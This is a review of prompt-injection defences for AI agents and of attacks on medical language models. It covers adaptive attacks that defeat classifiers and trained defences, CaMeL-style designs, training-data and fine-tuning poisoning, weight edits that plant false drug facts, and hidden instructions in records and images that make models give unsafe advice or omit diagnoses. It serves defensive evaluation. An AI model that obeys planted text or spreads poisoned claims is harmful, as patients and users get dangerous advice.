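In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed the usual ranking (system prompt, then user, then retrieved text) and called it the "instruction hierarchy". A typical training example pairs a user's request with a document containing a conflicting instruction, and the target answer fulfils the request and ignores the instruction. Two other training methods have a similar aim. StruQ adds reserved markers that separate the request from the data, and SecAlign trains the model to prefer answers that serve the user over answers that obey the document.

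Other developers change the prompt instead of the model's weights. Spotlighting puts markers around untrusted text and tells the model not to follow instructions between the markers. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.

Newer models resist known attacks much better. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same attack on several models in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants instructions in the text agents read while doing jobs such as paying bills. Without added defences, the attack succeeded in 58.6% of cases against GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, but in 6.9% against GPT-5.4-mini and 0.3% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Instruction ranking probably explains part of the improvement, but the attack text has been public since 2024, so developers may also have trained their models on it.

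### Classifiers that screen the input

A typical injection classifier is a small language model that developers fine-tune on harmless text and known attacks. It gives each passage a score, and the software removes or blocks passages above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also removes more harmless text. The classifier usually isn't given the user's request, so it scores a passage mostly by how much it sounds like a command.

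Some detectors rely on a test that the attacker isn't supposed to know about. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the document, and treats the document as malicious if the model fails. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the document.

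### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt. They attacked each defence with the kind of search loop that finds jailbreaks, in which a gradient method, a language model trained by reinforcement learning, an evolutionary search or a person proposed the attack texts. More than 500 people took part in an online contest.

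Most of the defences had originally reported success rates near zero. For example, the standard AgentDojo attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% against Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign. Adaptive automated attacks did far better:

| Defence | Approach | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, prompt sandwiching | Changes to the prompt | Above 95% |
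| RPO | Optimised prompt against jailbreaks | 98% |
| StruQ | Training | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training against jailbreaks | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret test | Every case tested |
| MELON | Second run | 95% |

Attackers got past MELON 76% of the time even when they didn't know how it worked, and 95% of the time when they did. Combining several classifiers didn't stop the attacks either.

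The automated search succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, and the human contestants, as a group, succeeded in all of them. At least one contestant beat each scenario, but this does not mean that a typical person could.

Nasr and colleagues assumed a powerful attacker. The attacker's search could use a detector's confidence score, which a stranger sending an email wouldn't see, and the team set no tight limit on computing power. The results therefore show that these defences can be broken, not how often an ordinary criminal would break them. The team also used different tests for different defences, so the figures of 71% for PIGuard and 96% for Meta SecAlign don't show which defence is better.

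### Why a fixed test set overstates safety

Let s(x) be the share of test cases in which attack text x works. A fixed test reports the average of s(x) over a list of known texts, X₀. An attacker needs only one good text and can search all the texts they are able to write, X:

- Fixed test: average of s(x) for x in X₀
- Adaptive attacker: maximum of s(x) for x in X

The average success rate of the attacks used to test a defence can be zero while a different attack succeeds almost every time. This is especially likely when developers build the defence from the same kind of attacks that they later use to test it. A classifier can then score perfectly by recognising a few stock phrases, but fail when someone rewords the instruction.

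A low score can also be due more to the model than to the defence. Claude Haiku 4.5 resisted the standard attack almost every time with no defence in place, so nearly any filter would have looked effective on it.

Adaptive tests are also limited, since an attack may fail only because the attacker was unskilled or gave up too soon. As Nasr and colleagues point out, failing to break a defence doesn't prove that it is robust.

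### CaMeL, a design that separates planning from reading

Nasr and colleagues didn't test designs that limit the agent's actions. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, is one of the strictest of these designs. It uses two language models and an interpreter, an ordinary program that carries out instructions exactly.

Suppose a doctor asks the hospital assistant to send a patient's latest blood results to the clinic that made the referral:

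1. The privileged model reads only the doctor's request. It writes a short program with steps to find the referral letter, extract the clinic's email address, fetch the blood results and send them to that address.
2. The interpreter runs the program. When it needs the address, it gives the letter to the quarantined model, which can return an answer but can't call tools or change the program.
3. The interpreter tags every piece of data with its sources and with the people allowed to read it.
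4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against security policies that the operator has written.

If the letter contains an instruction to send the full patient record to a stranger, the program has no step that would do so. But the letter can still supply a false email address, which the quarantined model might return as the clinic's. The tags protect against this. When the interpreter combines values a and b into a new value c, the tags combine too:

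sources(c) = sources(a) ∪ sources(b)

readers(c) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)

The new value keeps the sources of both inputs, and only people allowed to read both inputs may read it. The interpreter can detect that the address came from an outside letter and that the blood results are private. A sensible policy would then block the email or require the doctor to confirm the address. This check doesn't depend on the letter's wording, so rewriting the letter wouldn't help the attacker.

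CaMeL can still leak information indirectly. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) report in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that its designers demonstrated two such leaks. In one, the attacker causes an error under certain conditions, and whether the program stops reveals something about the private data.

Other designs are less strict. In Progent, a language model turns the user's request into rules about which tools the agent may use and with what inputs, and an ordinary program checks every call against those rules. DRIFT plans a sequence of actions and has a model judge any departure from it. ROPE blocks a sensitive action if an important detail, such as a payee's account number, came from untrusted text.

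### AutoDojo's cheaper adaptive attacks

Ma and colleagues tested these designs and the older defences against a less powerful attacker, who sees only how often each attack text works. In AutoDojo, Gemini 3.1 Pro analyses the most successful texts so far, suggests why others failed and writes a new one. It has six rounds to do this and isn't told which defence is in use.

The table gives results for 389 combinations of user task and attack goal in AgentDojo. "Tasks done" is the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed without an attack.

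| Defence | GPT-4o-mini: tasks done | Fixed attack | AutoDojo | GPT-5.4-mini: tasks done | Fixed attack | AutoDojo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 58.6% | 52.4% | 77.2% | 6.9% | 8.7% |
| Spotlighting | 59.6% | 51.7% | 46.8% | 70.2% | 3.1% | 5.4% |
| PromptGuard | 63.2% | 54.2% | 49.4% | 84.2% | 3.6% | 5.1% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 0.0% | 28.0% | 47.4% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| ProtectAI | 47.4% | 7.2% | 15.4% | 50.9% | 3.1% | 2.8% |
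| DataFilter | 64.9% | 12.6% | 33.4% | 71.9% | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| Progent | 63.2% | 8.2% | 7.7% | 73.7% | 1.8% | 1.5% |
| DRIFT | 49.1% | 2.6% | 6.4% | 50.9% | 0.3% | 1.0% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 52.6% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 6.4% | 4.4% | 66.7% | 0.5% | 1.8% |

PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28.0% of AutoDojo's. In one case, a bill contained a planted instruction to send money to the attacker, which PIGuard removed. AutoDojo then presented the attacker's account as updated payment details, written in the style of the bill. PIGuard detected nothing that sounded like a command, and the agent paid the attacker.

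On the newer GPT-5.4-mini, PIGuard reduced the share of successful attacks only slightly, from 8.7% with no defence to 5.1%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 30 percentage points.

AutoDojo sometimes did worse than the fixed attack because Ma and colleagues required it to write something new. A real attacker could use whichever worked better, so the higher of the two rates is the fairer estimate of risk.

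CaMeL let through at most 1.8% of attacks on any of the five models tested, and all of its failures were in travel tasks. ROPE and AutoDojo share some researchers, so an independent test of ROPE would be more convincing.

With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo also succeeded more often when the user's request left more for the agent to work out. It succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the request specified the action and all its details, 31.1% when the agent had to look up a detail, and 54.2% when the agent had to find out from a document what to do, as it would if a doctor asked it to "deal with this letter". The last figure comes from only 24 cases. The same pattern appeared in two of three groups of tasks in a second benchmark, AgentDyn.

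### A small test of Progent

Narisetty and colleagues tested whether an adaptive attack could defeat Progent. They work for LaunchSafe, which builds similar security tools, so they have a commercial interest in the result. Their agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. They ran the experiment three times on eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo groups.

The adaptive attack targeted the model that updates Progent's rules while the agent works, which is the only part of Progent that an attacker can influence with planted text. The text presented the malicious action as a routine step that someone had already authorised.

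| Tasks | No defence, standard attack | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack (workplace messaging) | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace (email and calendar) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The attack never worked on the workspace tasks, even with no defence, so they lower the averages without testing Progent. Without them, the averages are about 39%, 6% and 4%.

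The adaptive attack may have done worse than the standard one because its milder wording was less likely to make the agent act. Narisetty and colleagues tried only one template, written by hand, so their result is weak evidence of how a determined attacker would do. Ma and colleagues' results are stronger evidence for Progent. Their automated search succeeded in 0.5% to 7.7% of AgentDojo cases across five models, although it too had only six rounds.

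### Injection rates for recent commercial models

Companies now publish injection rates in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The table collects recent figures from accounts of these reports. Opus 4.5's rates come from Narisetty and colleagues, Opus 4.6's from VentureBeat, and Fable 5's from Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency's blog. GPT-5.6 Sol's rates come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. GPT-6 Sol's come from a small news site's article, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026).

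| Model | Test | How the rate is counted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Agent tasks, adaptive indirect attacks | At least one success in 1, 10 or 100 attempts | 4.7%, 33.6%, 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Coding, no added safeguards | 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a graphical interface, no added safeguards | At least one success in 1 or 200 attempts | 17.8%, 78.6% |
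| Claude Opus 4.6 | Using a graphical interface, with safeguards | At least one success in 200 attempts | 57.1% |
| Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) | Direct attacks by OpenAI's automated attacker | Share of attempts | 0.05% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect attacks on agents | Average share of attempts | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Sol (October 2026) | Direct attacks | 100% minus the robustness score | 0.01% |
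| GPT-6 Sol | Indirect attacks | 100% minus the robustness score | 2.87% |

These rates can't be used to rank the companies, because the tests use different tasks, attackers and ways of counting. The rate for Opus 4.6 alone ranges from 0% to 78.6%, depending on the setting and number of attempts. A hospital whose assistant clicks through web pages would learn little from a rate measured on coding tasks.

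Opus 4.5's figures also show why a single-attempt rate isn't enough. The attacker succeeded in 4.7% of single attempts, but in 63.0% of scenarios when given 100 attempts. If attempts were independent, the second figure would be 99%, so some scenarios must be much harder to attack than others.

OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5, which shares its underlying model with Fable 5, had the best result yet on an injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. The table is already slightly out of date because both companies released newer models in November, described in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

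### What protection costs

A defence that blocks harmless work may be too disruptive to keep switched on. In Ma and colleagues' AgentDojo tests, PIGuard and ProtectAI cut the number of completed tasks by a quarter to a half because they removed information the agent needed. CaMeL caused the largest drop on four of the five models.

CaMeL may lose less performance as models improve. Narisetty and colleagues cite the CaMeL paper's evaluation with o3, a stronger OpenAI model, in which CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. The privileged model has to write a correct program before seeing any documents, and a more capable model would probably do this better.

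More open-ended work is harder to protect. On AgentDyn, where agents have to respond to what they find along the way, an undefended GPT-4o-mini completed 46.7% of tasks. That share fell to 43.3% with ROPE, 25.0% with PIGuard, 18.3% with DRIFT, 6.7% with Progent and 1.7% with ProtectAI. Ma and colleagues didn't test CaMeL on AgentDyn because that would have required writing detailed policies for each group of tasks. In AgentDyn's original evaluation, CaMeL let through no attacks but completed no tasks.

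These designs also need more computation. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens as an undefended agent, and Progent made about 15 times as many calls to language models in Narisetty and colleagues' test.

When a defence can't determine whether an action is safe, it can ask the user to approve it. This avoids blocking legitimate tasks, but users may stop reading the approval requests. For example, a doctor who approves 40 actions a day would approve about 10,000 in 250 working days, and perhaps only one would be malicious. Narisetty and colleagues expect such fatigue and warn that attackers could also deceive the user, but they didn't measure either effect. The Progent paper tested the worst case by simulating a user who approves everything. Attacks succeeded only about 0.5% to 4.2% of the time, so most of the protection in that test didn't come from the user.

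### Whether the problem can be solved or only contained

Narisetty and colleagues report that OpenAI has said prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". David C of the NCSC takes a similar view. If they are right, training and filters are still worth using because they stop careless attackers, but developers should plan for some attacks to succeed.

The more hopeful view is based on SQL injection, which developers learned to prevent by changing how they build software rather than by getting better at recognising malicious text. Narisetty and colleagues argue that agents need the same kind of fix, outside the model. CaMeL comes close to providing one for unauthorised actions. If its policies are correct and the user's request is clear, even a persuasive document can't add a step to the plan.

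But CaMeL solves only part of the problem. It isn't designed to stop a planted document from making a summary false. It also trusts the user's message, so it would accept a hidden request placed there by one of the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found. And if the doctor wants the assistant to carry out any reasonable request in a referral letter, the assistant can't finish its plan before reading the letter.

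The two views are therefore compatible for many agents. An assistant that sends appointment reminders from a fixed template could be almost immune to injected actions, while one that handles a doctor's whole inbox would still need judgement that an attacker can influence. Researchers also haven't fully tested attacks that stay within the rules. For example, if an agent is allowed to send test results to a clinic, an attacker could get it to send the wrong patient's results. Narisetty and colleagues plan to test these attacks next.

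## Attacks on medical language models

Researchers have tested most known attacks in medical tasks, and most of the attacks worked. Companies have since replaced many of the models tested, and nearly every experiment gave the attacker access that a real attacker would first have to obtain.

### False claims in pretraining data

Alber and colleagues at New York University published the best-known study of poisoned medical training data in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025. They planted AI-written misinformation about topics from three fields in the Pile, a public pretraining dataset. TechSpot names general medicine and neurosurgery among the fields. NYU Langone, the team's hospital, says an attacker could get such text into real training data by hiding a fake article in a web page's code, where a crawler might collect it but visitors wouldn't see it. One of the team's examples was an invented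 study on the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

In one experiment, 2,000 false articles supplied one million of the 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001%, according to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*. Harmful answers rose by 4.8%. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers were wrong at this poison rate, but an unpoisoned model also gets some answers wrong.

The team used Llama 2 only to estimate what an attack would cost, and outsiders can't pretrain GPT-4. Some accounts wrongly suggest that the team poisoned both models.

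The effect is small compared with a backdoor's, which works almost every time, but the attack needs no trigger, so it can reach anyone who asks about the subject. In the closest test from 2026, by Graf and colleagues, instruction tuning removed most of the planted preferences, so Alber and colleagues' figures may overstate what would remain in a finished assistant.

### Poisoned fine-tuning and edited weights

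Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, attacked eight models using notes from MIMIC-III, a research database of real patient records. They tried to make the models discourage vaccination, recommend dangerous drug combinations and order unnecessary scans, using a malicious prompt and, separately, fine-tuning on harmful answers. The table shows how often three of the models made each recommendation.

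| Model | Recommendation | Original model | Malicious prompt | Clean fine-tuning | Poisoned fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Vaccine | 88.1% | 6.5% | 99.5% | 20.4% |
| GPT-4o | Dangerous drug combination | 1.0% | 61.2% | 0.5% | 60.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Vaccine | 99.5% | 2.5% | 100.0% | 12.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Dangerous drug combination | 3.0% | 86.0% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| PMC-Llama-13B (a medical model) | Vaccine | 36.0% | 11.9% | 88.6% | 2.5% |
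| PMC-Llama-13B | Dangerous drug combination | 2.5% | 11.4% | 1.5% | 74.1% |

PMC-Llama resisted the malicious prompt better than the others only because it was bad at following instructions.

The fine-tuning attack became more effective as the share of poisoned answers rose. For CT scans and X-rays, the effect levelled off when around 75% of the answers were poisoned. That is far more than the ten examples Sun and colleagues needed, perhaps because the clean answers here covered the same task as the poisoned ones and contradicted them.

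An attacker who can edit a model directly doesn't need any training examples. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, changed 1.1% of a model's weights, all in one layer. The layer multiplies a list of numbers k, which represents the text so far, by a matrix W. In its general form, the edit adds a simple second matrix made from two lists of numbers, u and v:

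(W + uvᵀ)k = Wk + u(vᵀk)

The attacker chooses v so that vᵀk is large when the text is about a particular drug and close to zero otherwise. The layer's output then shifts by a multiple of u, which makes a false statement more likely, but only for that drug. In one example, the edited model described nitroprusside, which lowers blood pressure, as a treatment for high blood sugar. It repeated the claim when the researchers rephrased the question.

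Han and colleagues tested 1,025 false medical facts. The edits made the false completions much more likely and left the model's performance on general text unchanged. An earlier study, *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* (Das, Tariq and colleagues, 2024), used a similar edit on BioGPT, a small model based on GPT-2.

Newer models have superseded all of these, although researchers were still testing Llama-3.3-70B in late 2026. Han and colleagues' method might be less effective today, as other older weight-editing attacks are, but the newer Lazarus attack shows that replacing the old models hasn't removed the danger.

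### Why standard medical benchmarks missed the damage

NYU Langone reports that common open benchmarks failed to detect Alber and colleagues' poisoned models. Yang, Jin and colleagues published scores for two versions of GPT-4o, one fine-tuned only on clean answers and the other only on poisoned answers. Each cell gives the clean model's score, then the poisoned model's.

| Fine-tuning task | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
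|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccines | 81.9% / 78.9% | 73.6% / 69.9% | 64.3% / 62.3% |
| Drugs | 80.8% / 80.2% | 73.1% / 71.7% | 67.7% / 61.2% |
| Scans | 80.2% / 81.5% | 72.4% / 72.7% | 61.6% / 64.3% |

The largest drop, 6.5 points, was probably not due to chance, since the standard errors were between 0.7 and 1.5 points. But the three clean models differed from one another by up to 6.1 points on the same benchmark. A hospital that saw only the poisoned model's score of 61.2% would have no reason to suspect poisoning.

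A benchmark averages over many subjects, which hides damage to one of them:

drop in score = share of questions on the poisoned subject × drop in accuracy on those questions

If three of 1,000 questions concern the poisoned drug, and the model goes from answering all three correctly to answering all three incorrectly, its score falls by 0.3 percentage points, well below the standard error of about 1.1 points on MedQA.

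Han and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they planted false statements matched to questions from the US medical licensing exam, 36.0% of Llama-3 8B's answers changed. An exam can therefore reveal the damage if it covers the poisoned facts, but a hospital doesn't know which facts those are.

Answering exam questions also differs from giving advice to users. The GPT-4o model trained to discourage vaccination recommended vaccines only 20.4% of the time but still scored 78.9% on MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions.

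Goh, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, recommend adding tests of multi-step clinical reasoning, such as OpenAI's HealthBench. They argue that manipulated logic is more likely to show when a model has to work through a complex case. They offer no experimental evidence for this, and such a test could reveal poisoning only if it covered the poisoned subject. A hospital could instead ask the model about every drug it commonly prescribes and compare the answers with a trusted reference. This would catch many planted falsehoods, but not a backdoor whose trigger did not appear in the questions.

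### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues proposed checking each answer, as the model produces it, against a biomedical knowledge graph. The graph stores medical facts as links between terms, such as a link from a drug to a disease it treats, and the check compares these links with the relationships in the answer. The method works with any model and runs on consumer hardware.

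In a simulation, the check caught 91.9% of the harmful content from poisoned models. Its F1 score, which combines the share of harmful content caught (recall) with the share of flags that were correct (precision), was 85.7%, according to *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*. From these two figures, precision can be worked out:

precision = (F1 × recall) / (2 × recall − F1) = (0.857 × 0.919) / (1.838 − 0.857) ≈ 0.80

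About one flag in five was therefore a false alarm. In normal use, false alarms would make up a much larger share of flags, because harmful answers would be rarer than in the simulation.

The check also depends on what the graph contains. It could flag correct advice about a treatment too new to be in the graph, and it might accept a drug that treats the disease but is dangerous for the patient.

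### Injected text in medical advice

For their malicious prompts, Yang, Jin and colleagues assumed that the attacker controls the model's instructions. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, tested what happens when an attacker tampers with a patient's messages. They scripted 12 conversations of six turns each and added text to the message in which the patient asks for treatment. Some of the added text promoted a product that seemed plausible for that patient, such as red ginseng. The rest cited invented studies and guidelines to support a dangerous drug.

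The attack succeeded in 102 of 108 attempts (94.4%), while the models made the same unsafe recommendations in 4 of 108 conversations without an attack. In 75 of the 108 attacked conversations, the model was still giving the unsafe advice at the last turn. The three models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, were small and have since been superseded. Only Claude resisted any of the attacks, including all three attempts to make it recommend thalidomide in pregnancy.

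The paper's widely quoted 91.7% success rate for extremely harmful advice seems to be the rate for the next category down. According to the paper's list of scenarios, the rate for extremely harmful advice was 42 of 45, or 93.3%.

In October 2025, the researchers tested three larger models on the thalidomide scenario, running it five times on each. This time, malicious code in the browser added instructions to the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug every time, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so four times. Five runs are too few for a precise rate, since a model that recommended the drug 55% of the time would still have a 5% chance of recommending it in all five runs. Newer models have since replaced these three as well.

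An attacker who controls the browser could simply change the answer on the screen, so the experiment is better evidence that models accept false medical evidence than that attackers would use this method.

### Injected text in patient records

An attacker is more likely to reach the model through a note in the patient's record. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *The Model Knows Better*, added one false passage to the case description in each of 591 exam questions. Of the eight kinds of passage they used, two gave the model an instruction and six were meant to persuade it, for example by attributing the wrong answer to a team of specialists.

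They also tested whether a team of agents would catch the false passage. In MDAgents and MedAgents, several LLM agents take the roles of clinicians and discuss the case before deciding. The table shows how often an answer that was correct without the attack changed to the attacker's choice. PromptArmor, which removes suspected injections, was the best of seven existing defences.

| System | Model | No defence | PromptArmor | Check against the patient's findings |
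|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | Qwen3.8-27B | 28.7% | 14.3% | 4.1% |
| MDAgents | Qwen3.8-27B | 26.8% | 15.0% | 3.7% |
| MedAgents | Qwen3.8-27B | 21.7% | 9.9% | 4.2% |
| Single model | Llama-3.3-70B | 52.2% | 17.7% | 5.6% |
| MDAgents | Llama-3.3-70B | 60.9% | 23.9% | 7.4% |

Discussion among the agents didn't reliably help, because every agent had read the same false passage. In MDAgents with Llama, most agents on a team agreed on a wrong answer in about a fifth of cases without an attack and almost two-thirds of cases with one.

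The last column shows Sakib and colleagues' defence. They found that models that had followed a false passage still rejected it 84% to 89% of the time when asked separately whether the patient's findings supported it. Their defence therefore separates findings, such as symptoms and test results, from judgements, such as diagnoses and recommendations. If any judgement supports the system's decision, a model checks each one against the findings alone. The system then removes the unsupported judgements and decides again. Accuracy on clean cases fell by no more than 0.4 points.

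The defence was less effective on open-ended questions when unsafe advice was planted in retrieved documents. There it reduced harmful answers from 26.5% to 14.1% for MDAgents with Qwen, and from 33.3% to 19.9% with Llama. It also assumes the findings are true, so a forged test result could count as evidence for the attacker's diagnosis.

Those open-ended questions come from the benchmark in *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026). Its 9,697 items include 644 attacks in the user's message and 582 in retrieved documents. A judge model rates the harm in each answer from 0 to 4. A rating of 2 or more counts as a successful attack, and 3 or more counts as severe harm.

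In tests on 13 open models, these two measures often diverged. Attacks through documents produced a larger share of moderate harm than direct attacks, and defences that lowered the attack success rate didn't always lower the rate of severe harm. A hospital therefore can't tell from an attack success rate alone how many serious injuries a defence would prevent. The benchmark's absolute rates are uncertain because 27% of the judge's ratings were unusable and were counted as unsafe in the main results.

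### Instructions hidden in medical images

In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) tested whether an instruction could make a model overlook a tumour. They used 18 images of confirmed cancers, including scans, skin photographs and microscope slides. They put the instruction in the typed prompt, in the cancer image, or in the image shown before it. Instructions in images were easy to see, very faint or very small.

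| Model | Tumours missed without an attack | Tumours missed with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

Faint or tiny text worked about as well as large, clear text against GPT-4o and Reka Core, but faint text was less effective against the two Claude models. Having a second copy of the model look for malicious content didn't solve the problem. A prompt that stressed ethical behaviour reduced successful attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 64.8% to 27.8%, but didn't reduce them on the other models.

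The study covered only 18 images, and the models missed 17% to 41% of obvious tumours even without an attack, which would make them unfit for diagnosis. Newer models have since replaced all four.

The closest retest, *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* (Zhang, Qadir and colleagues, 2026), tested four models on 100 surgical video clips, with tasks such as spotting bleeding or a sponge left in the patient. The table shows the models' accuracy.

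| Model | No attack | False text in the prompt | False text shown throughout the video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 74% | 26% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% | 45% | 50% |
| GPT-o4-mini-high | 65% | 21% | 24% |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 70% | 21% | 16% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better than its predecessor and sometimes warned about the text in the video, but it still lost more than a third of its accuracy. The attack could also cause false alarms. On clips without bleeding, text in the video that falsely reported bleeding cut Qwen's accuracy from 70% to 3%. These models, too, have newer successors, so the results don't show how well current ones resist the attack.

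### Omissions that doctors can't see

Attacks can also make a model omit information, which leaves a doctor no false statement to check. In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) hid instructions in discharge letters and medical images that made Gemma-3-27B, an open Google model, leave out the patient's diagnoses. Two physicians rated a sample of the model's answers and flagged almost none of these omissions. A doctor who also read the original letter could notice the gap, but would lose the time the summary was supposed to save. The knowledge-graph check would probably miss an omission too, because the answer contains no false claim.

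The researchers could often detect the attack from Gemma's internal activity. They used a second model to translate this activity into ordinary text, then had a judge model read either that text or Gemma's answer. For one form of the omission attack, the judge detected 49 of 50 cases from the translated activity and only two from the answers.

This method worked less well when the attacker wanted to promote a drug. One attack made Gemma recommend nifedipine in all 50 answers, and the judge detected seven cases from the internal activity and none from the answers. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which hospitals that rent their models usually don't have.

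### Testing the "100–500 samples" rule

In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) argue that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a healthcare AI system, however large its training set. For this threat analysis, they reviewed 41 security studies from 2019 to 2025 and applied the findings to eight hypothetical attacks, but ran no experiments.

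The reviewed experiments show that poisoning works in the laboratory, but many used standard datasets of everyday images or general text. None of the eight scenarios describes a real incident, and Abtahi and colleagues rate their confidence as medium for five and low for three. Their estimates that hospitals would take six to 12 months or longer to detect an attack come from expert judgement, but their summary lists these delays alongside the sample counts as empirical findings.

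Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned samples needed to create a backdoor stays nearly constant as the dataset grows, but their finding was for simple behaviours with a rare trigger. One scenario goes beyond this evidence by supposing that an insider could make a radiology model miss pneumonia in one group of patients by adding about 250 altered images to a million others. The trigger in that case is a whole group of patients, and the dataset may contain thousands of correctly labelled images from that group, which would teach the model the opposite of what the attacker wants.

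Abtahi and colleagues use repetition to explain why the poisoned samples' share of the training data wouldn't matter. If a developer trains on the data three to five times, 250 poisoned samples affect the model 750 to 1,250 times. But training repeats the clean samples just as often, so repetition can't be the explanation.

A few hundred poisoned samples may be enough for a simple backdoor or a small fine-tuning set, but this number isn't an established threshold for all medical AI. In experiments on language models, Hu and colleagues' backdoor never worked with 250 poisoned documents, and Yang, Jin and colleagues' attacks grew stronger as the share of poisoned data rose.

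### Whether privacy law hinders detection

Abtahi and colleagues also argue that laws protecting patients make poisoning harder to find. In one scenario, an attacker pays 200 to 500 people to visit clinics over 12 to 18 months and describe scripted symptoms. An AI note-taking tool records the visits accurately, and the hospital later trains other models on the notes. Each record looks genuine, so an investigator would have to compare many patients' visits to find the pattern.

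The US health privacy law HIPAA and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restrict such comparisons. According to Abtahi and colleagues, many hospitals avoid large-scale searches of identifiable records for fear of breaking these laws. Hospitals that train a shared model without exchanging records have a similar problem, because none can inspect the others' data.

However, Abtahi and colleagues acknowledge that both laws allow some data processing for healthcare operations and security, and they describe the difficulties as practical hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers. A hospital would have to document its reasons, limit who can see the data and set up a formal monitoring programme. Privacy law could therefore slow an investigation, but nobody has measured by how much. The fake-patient scenario is also one of the three in which Abtahi and colleagues have low confidence.

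### What hospitals expose

Attackers don't need hired patients if a hospital's AI tools already read text from outsiders:

| Tool | Text that outsiders can influence | Possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Note-taking tool | What the patient says during a visit | A false or misleading entry in the record |
| Assistant that answers patient messages | The message and any attachments | Unsafe advice, or disclosure of another conversation |
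| Agent that reads records | Imported notes, referral letters and scans | A wrong summary, a changed order or leaked data |
| Unapproved chatbot or agent | Anything staff paste into it or connect it to | Any of these, without the security team knowing |

Goh and colleagues suggest that a chatbot for patients should keep each user's conversation memory separate. They also suggest that a discharge assistant could draft changes to a patient's medication, but that a clinician should approve them before they enter the record.

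Some hospitals are already using agents. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on a survey of 250 health security and AI officials for Imprivata, a digital security company. The survey found that 28% of healthcare organisations used agents regularly and another 44% were piloting or testing them. Of the officials, 72% reported that people were deploying AI tools or agents without formal approval from the IT department.

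An official could answer yes to the last question because of a single chatbot, so the figure doesn't mean that 72% of tools lack approval. Imprivata also has a commercial interest in highlighting security gaps. The survey is reasonable evidence that unapproved use is common, but it doesn't measure how many of these tools can read patient records or how often anyone attacks them.

### Regulation and harm to patients

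As of late 2026, regulators' requirements on these attacks are mostly general. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) expects makers of AI medical devices to monitor performance throughout a product's life and to set out planned changes in advance. Abtahi and colleagues find that this guidance mainly addresses performance drift, not deliberate manipulation. They want the FDA to require tests for poisoning before it approves a device.

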